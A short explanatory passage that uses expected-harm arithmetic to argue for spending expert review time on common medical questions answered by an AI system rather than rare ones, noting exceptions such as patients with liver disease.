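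A better argument for reviewing common questions is that one review can protect many people. Suppose users ask the same question about a drug 10,000 times a year, the model answers it wrongly 2% of the time, and each error does 10 units of harm, for a total of 2,000 units a year. An expert could write one reliable answer for the system to use every time. The expert's time is better spent on this question than on an obscure one that comes up once, with a 30% chance of an error that does 1,000 units of harm, because the obscure question's expected harm is 300 units.

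The system would still have to recognise people for whom the standard answer is wrong, such as someone with liver disease who asks about a painkiller.

Common questions are also usually easier to check. Suppose a wrong answer would cause 1,000 units of harm whether the question is about a common drug or a rare disease. The model is wrong 2% of the time about the drug, and a reviewer corrects 90% of those errors. It is wrong 30% of the time about the disease, but the reviewer corrects only 20% of those errors. Reviewing one answer then prevents an average of 18 units of harm for the drug and 60 for the disease. But if the disease answer takes ten times as long to check, the reviewer prevents three times as much harm by spending that time on drug answers. The system could then decline the disease question and refer the person to a specialist.
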